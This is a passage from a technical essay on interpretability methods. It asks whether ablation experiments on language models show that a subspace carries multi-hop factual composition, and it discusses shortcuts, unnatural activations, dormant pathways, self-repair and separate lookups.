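In the *Physics of Language Models* experiment, correcting for guessing turns 50 percent with three options into 25 percent. Open questions have no obvious guessing rate g, so Yang and colleagues also asked each query with its subject removed. For example, a query about which country held the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year would refer to her only as "the person". If the model still gave the right answer, they discarded the query.

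Memorised shortcuts are harder to remove. A model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" because her name and the country often appear together, without working out her birth year or that year's host. Yang and colleagues found that in an older dataset of questions about celebrities, the subject and answer of 85 percent of the questions appeared together in a public training corpus. They built a dataset of 7,232 queries whose subjects and answers never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. Without these precautions, average latent composability was about three times as high.

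The clean results varied greatly with the kind of bridge entity. The best models scored over 80 percent when it was a country, but only about 6 percent when it was a year. Most of the clean queries had years as bridge entities, so GPT-4o scored 7.6 percent overall, compared with 92.8 percent when it could write out its reasoning. These are 2024 models, but the variation is a good reason to estimate c separately for each kind of bridge entity.

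Shortcuts can bias an ablation result in either direction. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 percent of the composed queries, each hop has an accuracy of 0.95, and the ablation lowers c on the remaining queries from 0.9 to 0.1. If the ablation leaves these shortcuts intact, composed accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.45, and the apparent c falls only from 0.98 to 0.50. If the ablation instead destroys the shortcuts and doesn't affect the hand-off, c will still appear to fall.

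Even benchmarks that supply the facts have a similar problem. *REALHOP* (2026) removed one supposedly necessary piece of evidence at a time from existing multi-hop questions. In the sample where this did the most harm, recent models still gave the right answer after about half of the deletions.

### When damage to the facts lowers c

A fall in c doesn't prove that the ablation hit a separate hand-off mechanism. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, the damaged part was the store of facts itself:

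| Share of memory experts deleted | Single-fact recall | Two-hop accuracy | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.807 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.997 | 0.524 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 0.020 | 0.03 |

At 50 percent deletion, recall was 0.791. With the original c of 0.81, that would give a two-hop accuracy of 0.51, but the model scored 0.02. The study measured recall on a random sample of facts rather than on the matched hops, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. One plausible explanation is that a damaged memory can still return a bridge entity clear enough for the model to name, but too distorted to start the next lookup.

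The model may also have more than one copy of each fact. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measured how much small transformers could learn and found that answering two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step seems to require learning each fact twice. A direct query might then depend on one copy and the composed query on the other. Losing the copy used by the composed query would lower c, even though the model lost a fact.

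I would therefore treat a fall in c as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the subspace has a role in composition. It rules out the simplest explanation, that the model just failed one of two ordinary recall steps.

### Reporting the excess

Researchers can measure the damage beyond what compounding explains by using only the multi-hop queries whose individual hops the model answers correctly both with and without the ablation. Failed direct recall can't account for a fall in multi-hop accuracy on these queries. Yang and colleagues follow the same principle when they compare models, using only questions whose hops every model knows.

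Suppose 160 of 200 queries qualify, and the composed answers are as follows:

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before ablation | 60 | 84 |
| Wrong before ablation | 4 | 12 |

The model got 144 right before the ablation and 64 after it, so c fell from 0.90 to 0.40. The excess damage is (84 − 4) / 160, or 50 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(84 + 4 − 80² / 160) / 160 = 0.043

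which gives a 95 percent interval of about 42 to 58 points. McNemar's test, which the Python library *evalci* (2026) includes, uses the same counts of 84 and 4 to test whether accuracy changed at all. The set includes composed queries that the intact model got wrong, so it also counts any answers that the ablation corrected.

The report should also include the 40 excluded queries, since they show how much ordinary recall the ablation destroyed. Asking about each hop in several wordings helps, because hops answered correctly only by luck make the hand-off between hops look worse than it is.

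Queries that share a bridge entity aren't independent evidence. Ten questions about spiders, for example, may all fail for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered and paired data. A simple alternative is to resample whole groups of related queries.

Small experiments need different methods for computing intervals. If 40 queries qualify and the ablated model gets none of them right, the usual normal approximation gives an interval of zero width for its accuracy, while an exact interval runs from 0 to about 9 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the standard intervals for paired comparisons are also unreliable with few questions, and recommends a paired Bayesian interval. A matched-hop version of the Claude experiment would need that interval because it would have only 50 two-hop prompts.

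## Could the ablation be breaking the model with unnatural activations?

Ablation can produce activations unlike any the model produces normally, and later layers may handle them badly. If composed queries are more sensitive to this disturbance than direct ones, their accuracy will fall more even if the subspace has no role in composition. This could explain a drop in composed accuracy that is larger than two ordinary recall steps can account for.

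### How one edit reaches every later layer

During training, a model's later layers only receive activations that its earlier layers produced. Suppose the coordinate along some direction is always between 4 and 6 on ordinary text. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they weren't trained to handle. This can do damage even if the ablated component is irrelevant to the task, because the components that matter read from the same residual stream, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out. When that study cut models down to the parts needed for one task, it had to keep more parts if it zeroed the rest.

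Normalisation also changes the parts of the activation at right angles to the subspace. Before each attention layer and each MLP, a typical transformer rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the ablation removes a part of length 6. The remainder has length 8, so normalisation makes it 25 percent larger than usual. An ablation that removes only 5 percent of the squared length enlarges the rest by just 2.6 percent. In a trained model, the normalisation scales normally vary little from one input to another, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, so a 25 percent change would be unusual.

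### Lost information and added disturbance

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* divides the damage from ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, such as a question about ants instead of spiders. It may also conflict with the rest of the activation, producing a state that no input would produce.

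Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove everything specific to the input from a fixed subspace. They differ in what they put there.

| Ablation | What it leaves in the subspace | How it can still disturb the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even what all inputs share | Zero may be far from any ordinary value |
| Mean | What the reference inputs have in common | The average may not resemble any real input |
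| Resample | A real value from another input | That value may contradict the rest of the activation |
| Optimal | The constant that harms predictions least | Even the best constant may suit some inputs badly |

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so any damage the first three do beyond that of optimal ablation must come from their replacement values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* measured this in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name in sentences about John and Mary. It ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. At least 89 percent of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the replacement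 value, not the loss of information. These figures come from whole components and a single task, so the share could be quite different for a subspace of the residual stream.

The same comparison can divide up an ablation gap. In this invented example, the researcher fits the best constant separately for each type of query, and the loss measures how far predictions move from the intact model's:

| | Loss under zero ablation | Loss under optimal ablation | Difference |
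|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Composed queries | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Setting the subspace to zero instead of the best constant accounts for three-quarters of the gap. The remaining 0.3 may include some disturbance from unnatural activations, since no constant is perfectly neutral.

If most of the composed queries have the answer "eight", the best-fitting constant may hide real damage by pushing the model towards "eight". The method also needs a fixed subspace, like the one Kean and Boix-Adsera used for logic problems. The J-lens ablation of Claude used new directions at every token position, so there was no single set of coordinates to fit a constant for.

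### Why composed queries might be more sensitive

The model may have more computation left after the edit on a composed query than on a direct one. By the middle layers, a model answering "The number of legs on a spider is" may already have retrieved "eight" and only need to carry it to the output. On the composed version, it may have only just identified the spider, so the second lookup would have to run on disturbed activations. This is a plausible conjecture, and it depends on which layers the researchers ablate.

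Another conjecture is that a distorted representation of the spider might be clear enough for the model to name the spider but not to start the second lookup. The same thing may have happened in the experiment with deleted memory experts.

Thinner margins are the best-supported reason, though researchers have to measure them to know how much of a particular gap they explain.

Missing information explains only part of the drop in He and Wu's model. The rest is the nearest thing to a direct example of this problem. An unfamiliar state could have caused it, but so could the lack of a good fallback.

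### Matching the size of the change

Random directions are a weak control for disturbance if removing them barely moves the activation, as in the earlier comparison with J-lens directions.

Suppose an activation in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has length 10, and the ten target directions hold a part of length 3. Ten random directions hold a part of length about 0.5. There are at least two ways to make the random edit as large as the targeted one:

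| Edit | Distance moved | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ten target directions | 3 | 9.5 |
| Remove ten random directions | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Subtract six times the part in the ten random directions | 3 | 10.3 |
| Remove 369 random directions | 3 | 9.5 |

Subtracting six times the random part moves the activation the right distance, but it reverses that part and increases its size from 0.5 to 2.5 instead of removing it. This lengthens the activation, so normalisation shrinks everything else, whereas the targeted ablation makes everything else larger.

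Removing 369 random directions moves the activation as far as the targeted ablation does and leaves it the same length. (These directions hold 9 percent of the squared length because they make up 9 percent of the dimensions.) But this removes a little of every concept in the activation, while the targeted ablation removes a few concepts almost completely. A closer match would remove a concept that is strongly active but irrelevant to the question. For example, it could remove the concept of Lisbon when the prompt is "My neighbour in Lisbon asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The answer is". If removing Lisbon moves the activation as far as removing the spider does and the model still answers "eight", the size of the change can't explain the damage from removing the spider.

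Anthropic's paper doesn't report that its two-hop control matched the ablation in size of edit. Even a perfect match would leave some doubt, because a small edit can also disrupt the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that swapping one direction of an activation never moves it further than swapping the whole activation, but can switch on a pathway that the whole swap doesn't.

### How far edited activations drift

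Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, asked how often interventions push activations outside their natural range, and part of their answer is geometric. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 5 centred on zero. Taking the first coordinate from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc because it is 7.1 from the centre. Each coordinate is normal, but the two never occur together. Resample ablation carries the same risk because it combines part of one activation with the rest of another.

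The researchers then measured the drift in language models for three methods:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features
- swapping learned subspaces, using a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS)

They compared natural and edited activations using earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one cloud must move, on average, to match another cloud. All three methods produced larger distances than the baseline, which was the distance between sets of natural activations. They didn't test projecting out a subspace, so these results make drift likely under ablation but don't show how large it would be.

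Drift can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix that sends the added part to zero, the layer's output doesn't change. A later layer may also depend only on the sign of a coordinate, so changing it from 2 to 7 has no effect. Grant and colleagues stress that whether drift matters depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

They also built a small network to show how drift can mislead. It assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and to class B otherwise. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation changed the answer to A, as expected. But for one of the two class B inputs, the whole change came from a unit that stays at zero for every natural input of either class, so the intervention relied on a mechanism the network never normally uses.

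The same network misclassifies the average of its natural class A activations. The two activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), score 0.25 and 0.5, but their mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores zero, which puts it in class B. Mean ablation can create an unnatural state in the same way, although it usually makes a smaller change than zeroing.

In an extended version of the network, an edit left a unit closer to its threshold, which had no visible effect in one context but changed the answer in another. An ablation could similarly leave direct recall intact and cause errors only when a composed query adds context. Nobody has shown that this happens with real multi-hop queries. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move activations and testing the interventions in varied contexts, though no test can cover every context.

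Their proposed correction applies to learned swaps. If a swap should produce an activation that represents Bill in the hospital, they average natural activations that already represent this. During training, they penalise the swap for ending up far from that average. In a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the drift without lowering the swap's success rate. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty alone cut the drift along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspaces worked better on classes they had not been trained on. They caution that reducing drift lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

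This correction is hard to apply to ablation because there is no obvious target. A model can naturally represent an ant in place of a spider, but it may have no natural state in which it represents no animal after processing text about an animal that spins webs.

### Dormant pathways

The worry about subspaces in particular goes back to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, in which Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion". Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden value is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

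Now take an input of 1 and swap in part of the activation for an input of 5, along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which lies halfway between the disconnected and dormant directions:

1. The coordinates along v are 0.71 for the first input and 3.54 for the second. The difference of 2.83 comes entirely from the disconnected value.
2. The swap adds 2.83v, or (2, 2, 0), and changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
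3. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output changes exactly as if v carried the answer, but h₃, which actually carries it, is still 1. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone would have had no effect. Swapping along v changes the output because v picks up a difference in a value that doesn't affect the output and writes half of that difference into a value that does.

Ablation can produce the same illusion. Zeroing the coordinate along v turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The output becomes 0 for every input, because the dormant value now cancels h₃. Writing any other constant along v also gives the same output for every input. Even under optimal ablation, v would therefore seem to carry all the information, although h₃ still holds the answer. The loss under optimal ablation is thus only an upper limit on the damage from missing information.

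Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the two names in the sentences about John and Mary, first inside an MLP and then in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the model favors the wrong name on average.

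| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that later layers can't read. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model choose the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, so the researchers recommend searching for subspaces there.

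They also studied an edit that subtracts an activation's projection onto a direction, as zero ablation does, except that the direction can have any length. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, this edit closely reproduced the effect of ROME's edits to facts, and it stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing didn't locate those facts.

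Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also criticise a related experiment on factual recall for training and testing each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

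Their most technical objection is that even h₃ fails the test for an illusion, because removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves only 20 percent of its effect. This calculation uses the remaining part at its shortened length, but Wu and colleagues say the original code rescales it to length one. Rescaling restores the full effect of h₃, but it also restores the full effect of the illusory direction v. The test therefore can't separate the two in a network with only one output, so the toy example doesn't settle the dispute. The GPT-2 results are better evidence because the test gave different results there for the MLP and the residual stream.

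*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible, and argues that values from different inputs can then be combined without creating unnatural activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that when DAS was trained to find a direction with the largest effect, it often changed the output at places in the network where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of these changes were small, and they came largely from shifts in what the model attended to.

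The illusion is therefore a greater concern for subspaces found by searching for a large effect, like the one in the date experiment. J-lens directions are probably less prone to it because they come from averaged gradients, with no search for the most damaging direction. But this is an inference from results about swaps.

### What fluent text can rule out

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still write grammatically and understand what it read under the ablation that ruined its two-hop answers. This is the best evidence against a general breakdown, because if the edited activations had disrupted the later layers generally, those abilities should have suffered too.

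The maths results also suggest that the ablation isn't disrupting the model in general. Writing out the working helped, even though the model had to produce many tokens in a row from ablated activations, which would have given a general disruption more chances to cause errors.

With the subspace zeroed, the model's continuations of ordinary text were more generic, as we would expect if it had lost specific information. If zeroing had made the model treat one input as another, we would expect more answers that were specific but wrong, such as six legs instead of eight. Categorizing the wrong answers to the two-hop prompts would test this more directly.

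None of this rules out a disturbance that affects only some tasks. Fluent text is an easy test to pass, because many different words can continue a sentence, while a two-hop question usually has one right answer. Each line of written working may also be an easy step that the model can get right despite some disturbance. And a dormant pathway can disrupt some computations and not others, because it affects only the parts of the network that read it. The incoherent responses that Anthropic saw with stronger ablations suggest that strong ablations do disturb the model, and the lowest two-hop scores came from the ablation that covered the most layers.

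## Does a spared direct query show that the fact lies elsewhere?

When an ablation ruins a composed query and spares the direct one, the removed subspace may still have held the fact. Success on the direct query shows only that the model still had some way to reach the answer. It may have used a second copy of the fact, looked the fact up again from the words of the prompt, or relied on a part of the representation that the ablation missed.

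*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup components, which have no visible effect until the main component is removed. Tests on the intact model can fail to distinguish them from irrelevant components. Suppose components A and B each hold a usable copy of a fact, and the model answers 95 percent of direct queries correctly. Removing either one alone leaves accuracy at 95 percent, while removing both lowers it to 20 percent. A researcher who removed only one would wrongly conclude that it did not hold the fact.

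### The prompt still names the subject

The direct query "The number of legs on a spider is" contains the word "spider". In the composed query, the model has to infer "spider" from "spins webs" and keep that result until the second lookup. If an ablation removes the concept of a spider in both cases, attention in later layers can still reach the residual stream at the word "spider" in the direct query. Much of what the early layers wrote there may survive, because even a thorough J-lens ablation leaves most of the activation in place.

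Suppose the model normally carries "spider" through the subspace for both queries, and the ablation makes that route fail 90 percent of the time. If the model can also read "spider" from the prompt in the direct query, and this second route works 90 percent of the time, accuracy on the direct query is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. The composed query has no second route, so its accuracy is 0.10. The gap is 81 points, even though both queries relied on the subspace in the same way before the ablation.

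There is good evidence that later layers can do a lookup that normally happens earlier. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a set of layers that could process the name well enough for the model to answer "German", but no longer could if any layer in the set was bypassed. To bypass a layer, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates and passed Merkel's representation straight to a later layer.

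For most facts, Hochman and colleagues found at least one alternative set of layers that was enough on its own. These alternatives were longer and deeper than the sets the models normally use. The experiment bypassed whole layers rather than removing a subspace, but it shows that a model can start from a name late in the network and still retrieve the fact.

A more extreme case is Huginn, one of the looped models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Huginn runs the same four layers 16 times and adds the encoded prompt back in each time. An unspoken answer stayed readable through all 16 passes because Huginn recomputed it from the prompt on every pass, rather than storing it. When the researchers cut off the prompt from the eighth pass onwards, the answer's median rank among all vocabulary tokens worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about chance. When they substituted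 another prompt's encoding, the final output changed to that prompt's answer in all 30 configurations. An ordinary transformer doesn't add the prompt back in, so its backup is probably weaker.

The model could also recover on a composed query by inferring the spider again from "spins webs", but it would need enough remaining layers to repeat the first lookup and then do the second.

A swap experiment by Gurnee and colleagues seems to count against this explanation. When they replaced one country's J-lens direction with another's, the answers to direct queries usually followed the swap, even though the prompt still named the original country. However, a swap introduces a competing subject, while an ablation only weakens the original one. The word "France" in the prompt may be enough to restore the representation of France after an ablation, but not enough to override China after a swap.

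### The protocol may protect the answer

The J-lens ablation of Claude exempts tokens that the intact model was likely to output. This has different consequences for the two types of query:

| Item | Direct query | Composed query |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | The ablation can remove its direction, but the prompt contains the word | The ablation can remove its direction, and the prompt doesn't contain the word |
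| Eight | Exempt, as a likely next token | Exempt, as a likely next token |

The model has to retrieve only the answer on a direct query, and the protocol protects that answer, whereas a composed query requires two items and the protocol usually protects only the second. The model could therefore still answer a direct query after the ablation even if the J-space normally carried "eight" from the point of retrieval to the output. This is an inference from the published protocol, and nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

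The exemption made sense because Gurnee and colleagues were studying silent reasoning. Without it, removing the direction for "8" might stop the model from saying "8" however it had reached the answer. Both types of query could then fail, which would show little about reasoning.

The same choice makes the protocol a poor test of where the answer to a direct query is held. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that seem independent of the J-space. If the evidence is that recall survives this ablation, it shows only that recall can work without the removed directions. Recall could still depend on the J-space, because the protocol left the direction most relevant to the answer in place.

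The exemption could matter more if retrieval happens early. In Hochman and colleagues' worked example, Merkel's representation already contained enough to answer "German" after layer 9, about a quarter of the way through either model. Coherent J-space content in Claude begins at about 38 percent of the model's depth. If Claude also retrieves simple facts early, an ablation that starts there would be too late to stop retrieval. It could only interfere with carrying the answer forward, and the answer's direction is exempt from the ablation.

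The protection is imperfect because J-lens directions overlap. In Ouro, the other looped model, the directions for different numbers have an average cosine similarity of 0.64. At that similarity, projecting out one direction would remove about 41 percent (0.64²) of another's squared length. Removing "seven" could therefore damage "eight", although close alternatives like these will often be among the ten exempt tokens too. The exemption also doesn't guarantee that recall survives, as the fall in TriviaQA scores shows.

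### The model may rebuild what was removed

Self-repair is when later components compensate for the ablation of earlier ones. If a model loses "eight" at one layer and recovers it by the output, it still answers the direct query correctly, even though the ablation removed something it was using.

Ouro makes this easy to study because it runs its 48 layers four times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares removing only the direction for the concept the prompt asks about with removing ten directions. The researchers ran the intact model, found the ten J-lens directions that best reconstructed each activation, and projected out their span in a second run. The table shows how many initially correct answers remained correct.

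| Model and place of ablation | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, second loop only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, second to fourth loops | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, control directions | 42 of 42 | 37 of 42 |
| Qwen, layers 24–48 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| Qwen, control directions | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 |

The first row shows most clearly why a spared query can mislead. When the researchers removed one direction in Ouro's second loop, the model lost no answers. When they removed the same direction in all the remaining loops, it lost 12. The model could evidently make up for the first removal when the later loops ran undisturbed, so the spared answers didn't show that the direction was unimportant.

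The swap experiments show this recovery in progress. The researchers inserted another concept in the second loop only. In the trials that failed, the new concept's answer reached a median rank of 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had recomputed the original answer from the context.

The fall from 42 answers to 6 is harder to interpret. The study attributes it to the width of the ablation, but the ten-direction procedure doesn't exempt likely outputs, so the ten directions may have included the answer's. Removing the answer's direction alone was already very damaging in Ouro, so some of the extra damage may come from blocking the answer directly.

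The ten-direction control shows that removing the directions of ten random words doesn't ruin the answers. Like the one-direction control, though, it probably disturbed the activation much less than the real ablation did.

Qwen is more like Claude because it runs each layer only once. Ablating ten directions instead of one made Qwen get only three more answers wrong. This could mean that Qwen depends less on the J-space, or that the J-lens misses more of what Qwen uses. With 50 directions, the same reconstruction method explained 21.5 percent of the variance in Ouro's activations but only 4.3 percent in Qwen's.

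### Repair that was there all along

Not everything that looks like repair is a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components constantly push against others, and that ablation merely releases the opposition. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with between seven and nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal λ from those neurons, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is its value for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution of each later component r:

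E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ_r is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. Suppose the main neuron adds 3 logits to the correct answer's margin, and a counterweight has an own contribution of 0.2 and a slope of −0.6. In the intact model, the counterweight contributes 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Setting the signal to neutral removes the neuron's 3 logits but raises the counterweight's contribution to 0.2, so the margin falls by 2.4 logits. The counterweight follows the same rule in both cases, though it can look as if it started compensating only after the change.

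Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for models in general, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that layers correct one another during ordinary forward passes, many of them on nearly every token, so some correction happens without an ablation.

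If this account is right, a model can keep a correct answer without retrieving the fact a second time, because other components still promote the answer and the counterweights suppress it less. The ablation would then understate how much the removed signal mattered. But counterweights should soften the damage to composed queries too, so they don't easily explain why only direct queries survive. They also don't fit well with Ouro's swap results, in which the original answer regained the lead after a new one had displaced it.

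### What the ablation misses

The model can also still answer a query correctly because the ablation never fully removed the information. Unlike with repair, the information is still in the activation immediately after the edit, before any later layer acts.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths problems in eleven languages. They estimated a subspace for language from translations of the same problems, projected it out of the activations, and checked whether a linear probe could still identify the language. In three of the four models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the ablation fell to between 24 and 36 percent at selected middle layers, compared with 9 percent for guessing. A new probe trained on the ablated activations scored above 99.7 percent in every setting. The researchers tested each layer separately, without running the edited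 activations through the rest of the model, so later layers couldn't have rebuilt the language information.

The first probe's failure did not prove that the language information was gone, though it could easily have been mistaken for proof. At the middle layers where the subspaces captured least, a ten-dimensional subspace captured less than half of the variation between translations, which left plenty for a new probe to use.

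Punglia and colleagues caution that the model may not use the information that survives an edit. In their own results, having that information wasn't enough for normal behaviour. One edit to a ten-dimensional language subspace in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the share of responses in the right language from 99.8 to 80.6 percent. A direct query that still succeeds is different, because the model can evidently still reach the answer. It is unclear whether it does so through a remnant of the same representation or something separate.

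The J-lens experiments on Claude leave the same question open for numbers. Swapping one small number's direction for another's didn't change the answers to direct queries. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of them may not line up with the J-lens directions for number words. If the model still answered a direct query about numbers correctly after an ablation, only the first explanation would mean that the fact lies elsewhere.

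For bridge entities, the missed part, which lies outside the J-space, seems to matter less than the part inside. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each bridge entity from prompts that implied it in different ways, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping it for another entity's changed the answer to match the new entity in 61 percent of 90 two-hop prompts, compared with 28 percent for swapping the outside part. When they swapped the outside part but held the bridge entity's J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate dropped to 6 percent.

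A J-lens ablation may therefore remove the useful part of a bridge entity more completely than that of a number. In that case, it would hurt composed queries more than direct ones, even if both items normally passed through the J-space.

### A second lookup in another place

A model may also retrieve the same fact in different places for direct and multi-hop queries. If so, a correct direct answer after ablation would show only that the copy used for direct queries was intact.

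Much of the evidence comes from attempts to edit facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, studied GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Earlier work had found that, for direct queries, shallow MLP layers retrieve the fact at the subject's position. On two-hop queries, the bridge entity was most readable at the last token in layers 15–17, and the answer in layers 21–24. Reducing the bridge entity's logits in the MLP outputs of layers 17–21 made the answer less likely, while reducing an irrelevant token's logits had almost no effect. The second lookup therefore seemed to happen in later layers than a direct lookup, and at the last token instead of the subject.

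This would explain why an edit can change a model's direct answers but not its multi-hop answers. Suppose an edit to the shallow layers changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model outputs "Hartford" when asked directly, but may still output "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Barcelona is located. With the editing method PMET, the model answered 64.3 percent of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but 2.9 percent when it was the second.

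Zhang and colleagues then added a second edit to deeper layers, using two-hop prompts:

| Where they edited | Multi-hop accuracy | Direct queries giving the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow layers, with direct prompts | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Deeper layers, with two-hop prompts | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Both | 28.4% | 99.6% |

The deeper edit helped more with multi-hop questions, as we would expect if the model used separate lookups. But it also changed two-thirds of the direct answers, so the two types of query can't depend on entirely separate sets of weights. The team also built its two-hop editing prompts from facts in the benchmark it used for testing, so some of the improvement may come from using similar chains in the edit. A successful edit is also weak evidence of where the model originally stored the fact.

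*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes value neurons, which make the answer more likely, from query neurons, which activate value neurons. In GPT-J, ablating the 100 most important query neurons in layer 16 reduced two-hop performance by 46 percent, and ablating those in layer 18 reduced it by 62 percent. The number of active value neurons in layers 17–19 fell from 77 to 17. This damage did not require removing the value neurons, so an ablation can break the second lookup while leaving the information it would retrieve in place.

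Editing both kinds of layer raised multi-hop accuracy from PMET's 37 percent to 46 percent in GPT-J, and from 21 to 58 percent in Qwen3-8B. The most important layers were the same across subjects in GPT-J but varied by subject in Qwen3-8B. Ablating a fixed range of layers could therefore affect the second lookup for some facts but not for others.

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) identified the neurons that contributed most to each fact on direct queries, then measured their average activation on two-hop questions. Without written reasoning, activation was 8 to 13 percent lower than on direct queries in Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The paper interprets this as weaker recall, but it assumes that the same neurons represent a fact in both settings. If they don't, other neurons could have taken over part of the recall.

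The neurons identified with direct queries were still important for two-hop questions. Setting the neurons for both facts to zero made 64 to 92 percent of correct two-hop answers wrong, compared with 4 to 26 percent for random neurons. This is evidence against a completely separate store for composed queries. However, the study chose neurons for their contribution to the right answer, so some may help express the answer rather than retrieve the fact.

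The second lookup doesn't always come later, either. Liu and colleagues found that items from later hops were often easier to read at the last token than items from earlier hops, even in shallow layers. They suggest that the context can prompt a model to recall a later fact before it has explicitly worked out the bridge entity.

A model can use the same copy of a fact for direct and composed queries. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, some of the small models had a shared memory that they could read several times. In the looped version, a direct query and the second hop of a composed query used the same memory expert for every fact tested. When a first-hop fact in the memory was edited, 71 to 96 percent of two-hop answers changed to match, across the looped and ordinary versions of the memory model. In an ordinary transformer without the shared memory, at most 3 percent did, even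 though the edit had changed the direct answer. A spared direct query would be fairly good evidence that the fact itself was intact in the looped memory model, because the composed query reads the same entry. It would be weaker evidence in the ordinary transformer, where the composed query may depend on a copy that the direct query never uses.

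## Which experiments can tell the explanations apart?

A swap is more informative than an ablation because we can predict the particular new answer it should produce. Suppose we delete the model's representation of "spider" while it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and its answer is wrong. Several of the explanations so far could account for that. But if we replace "spider" with "ant" and the answer becomes "6", general damage is a poor explanation, since a damaged model could give thousands of other wrong answers.

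### Swapping the bridge entity

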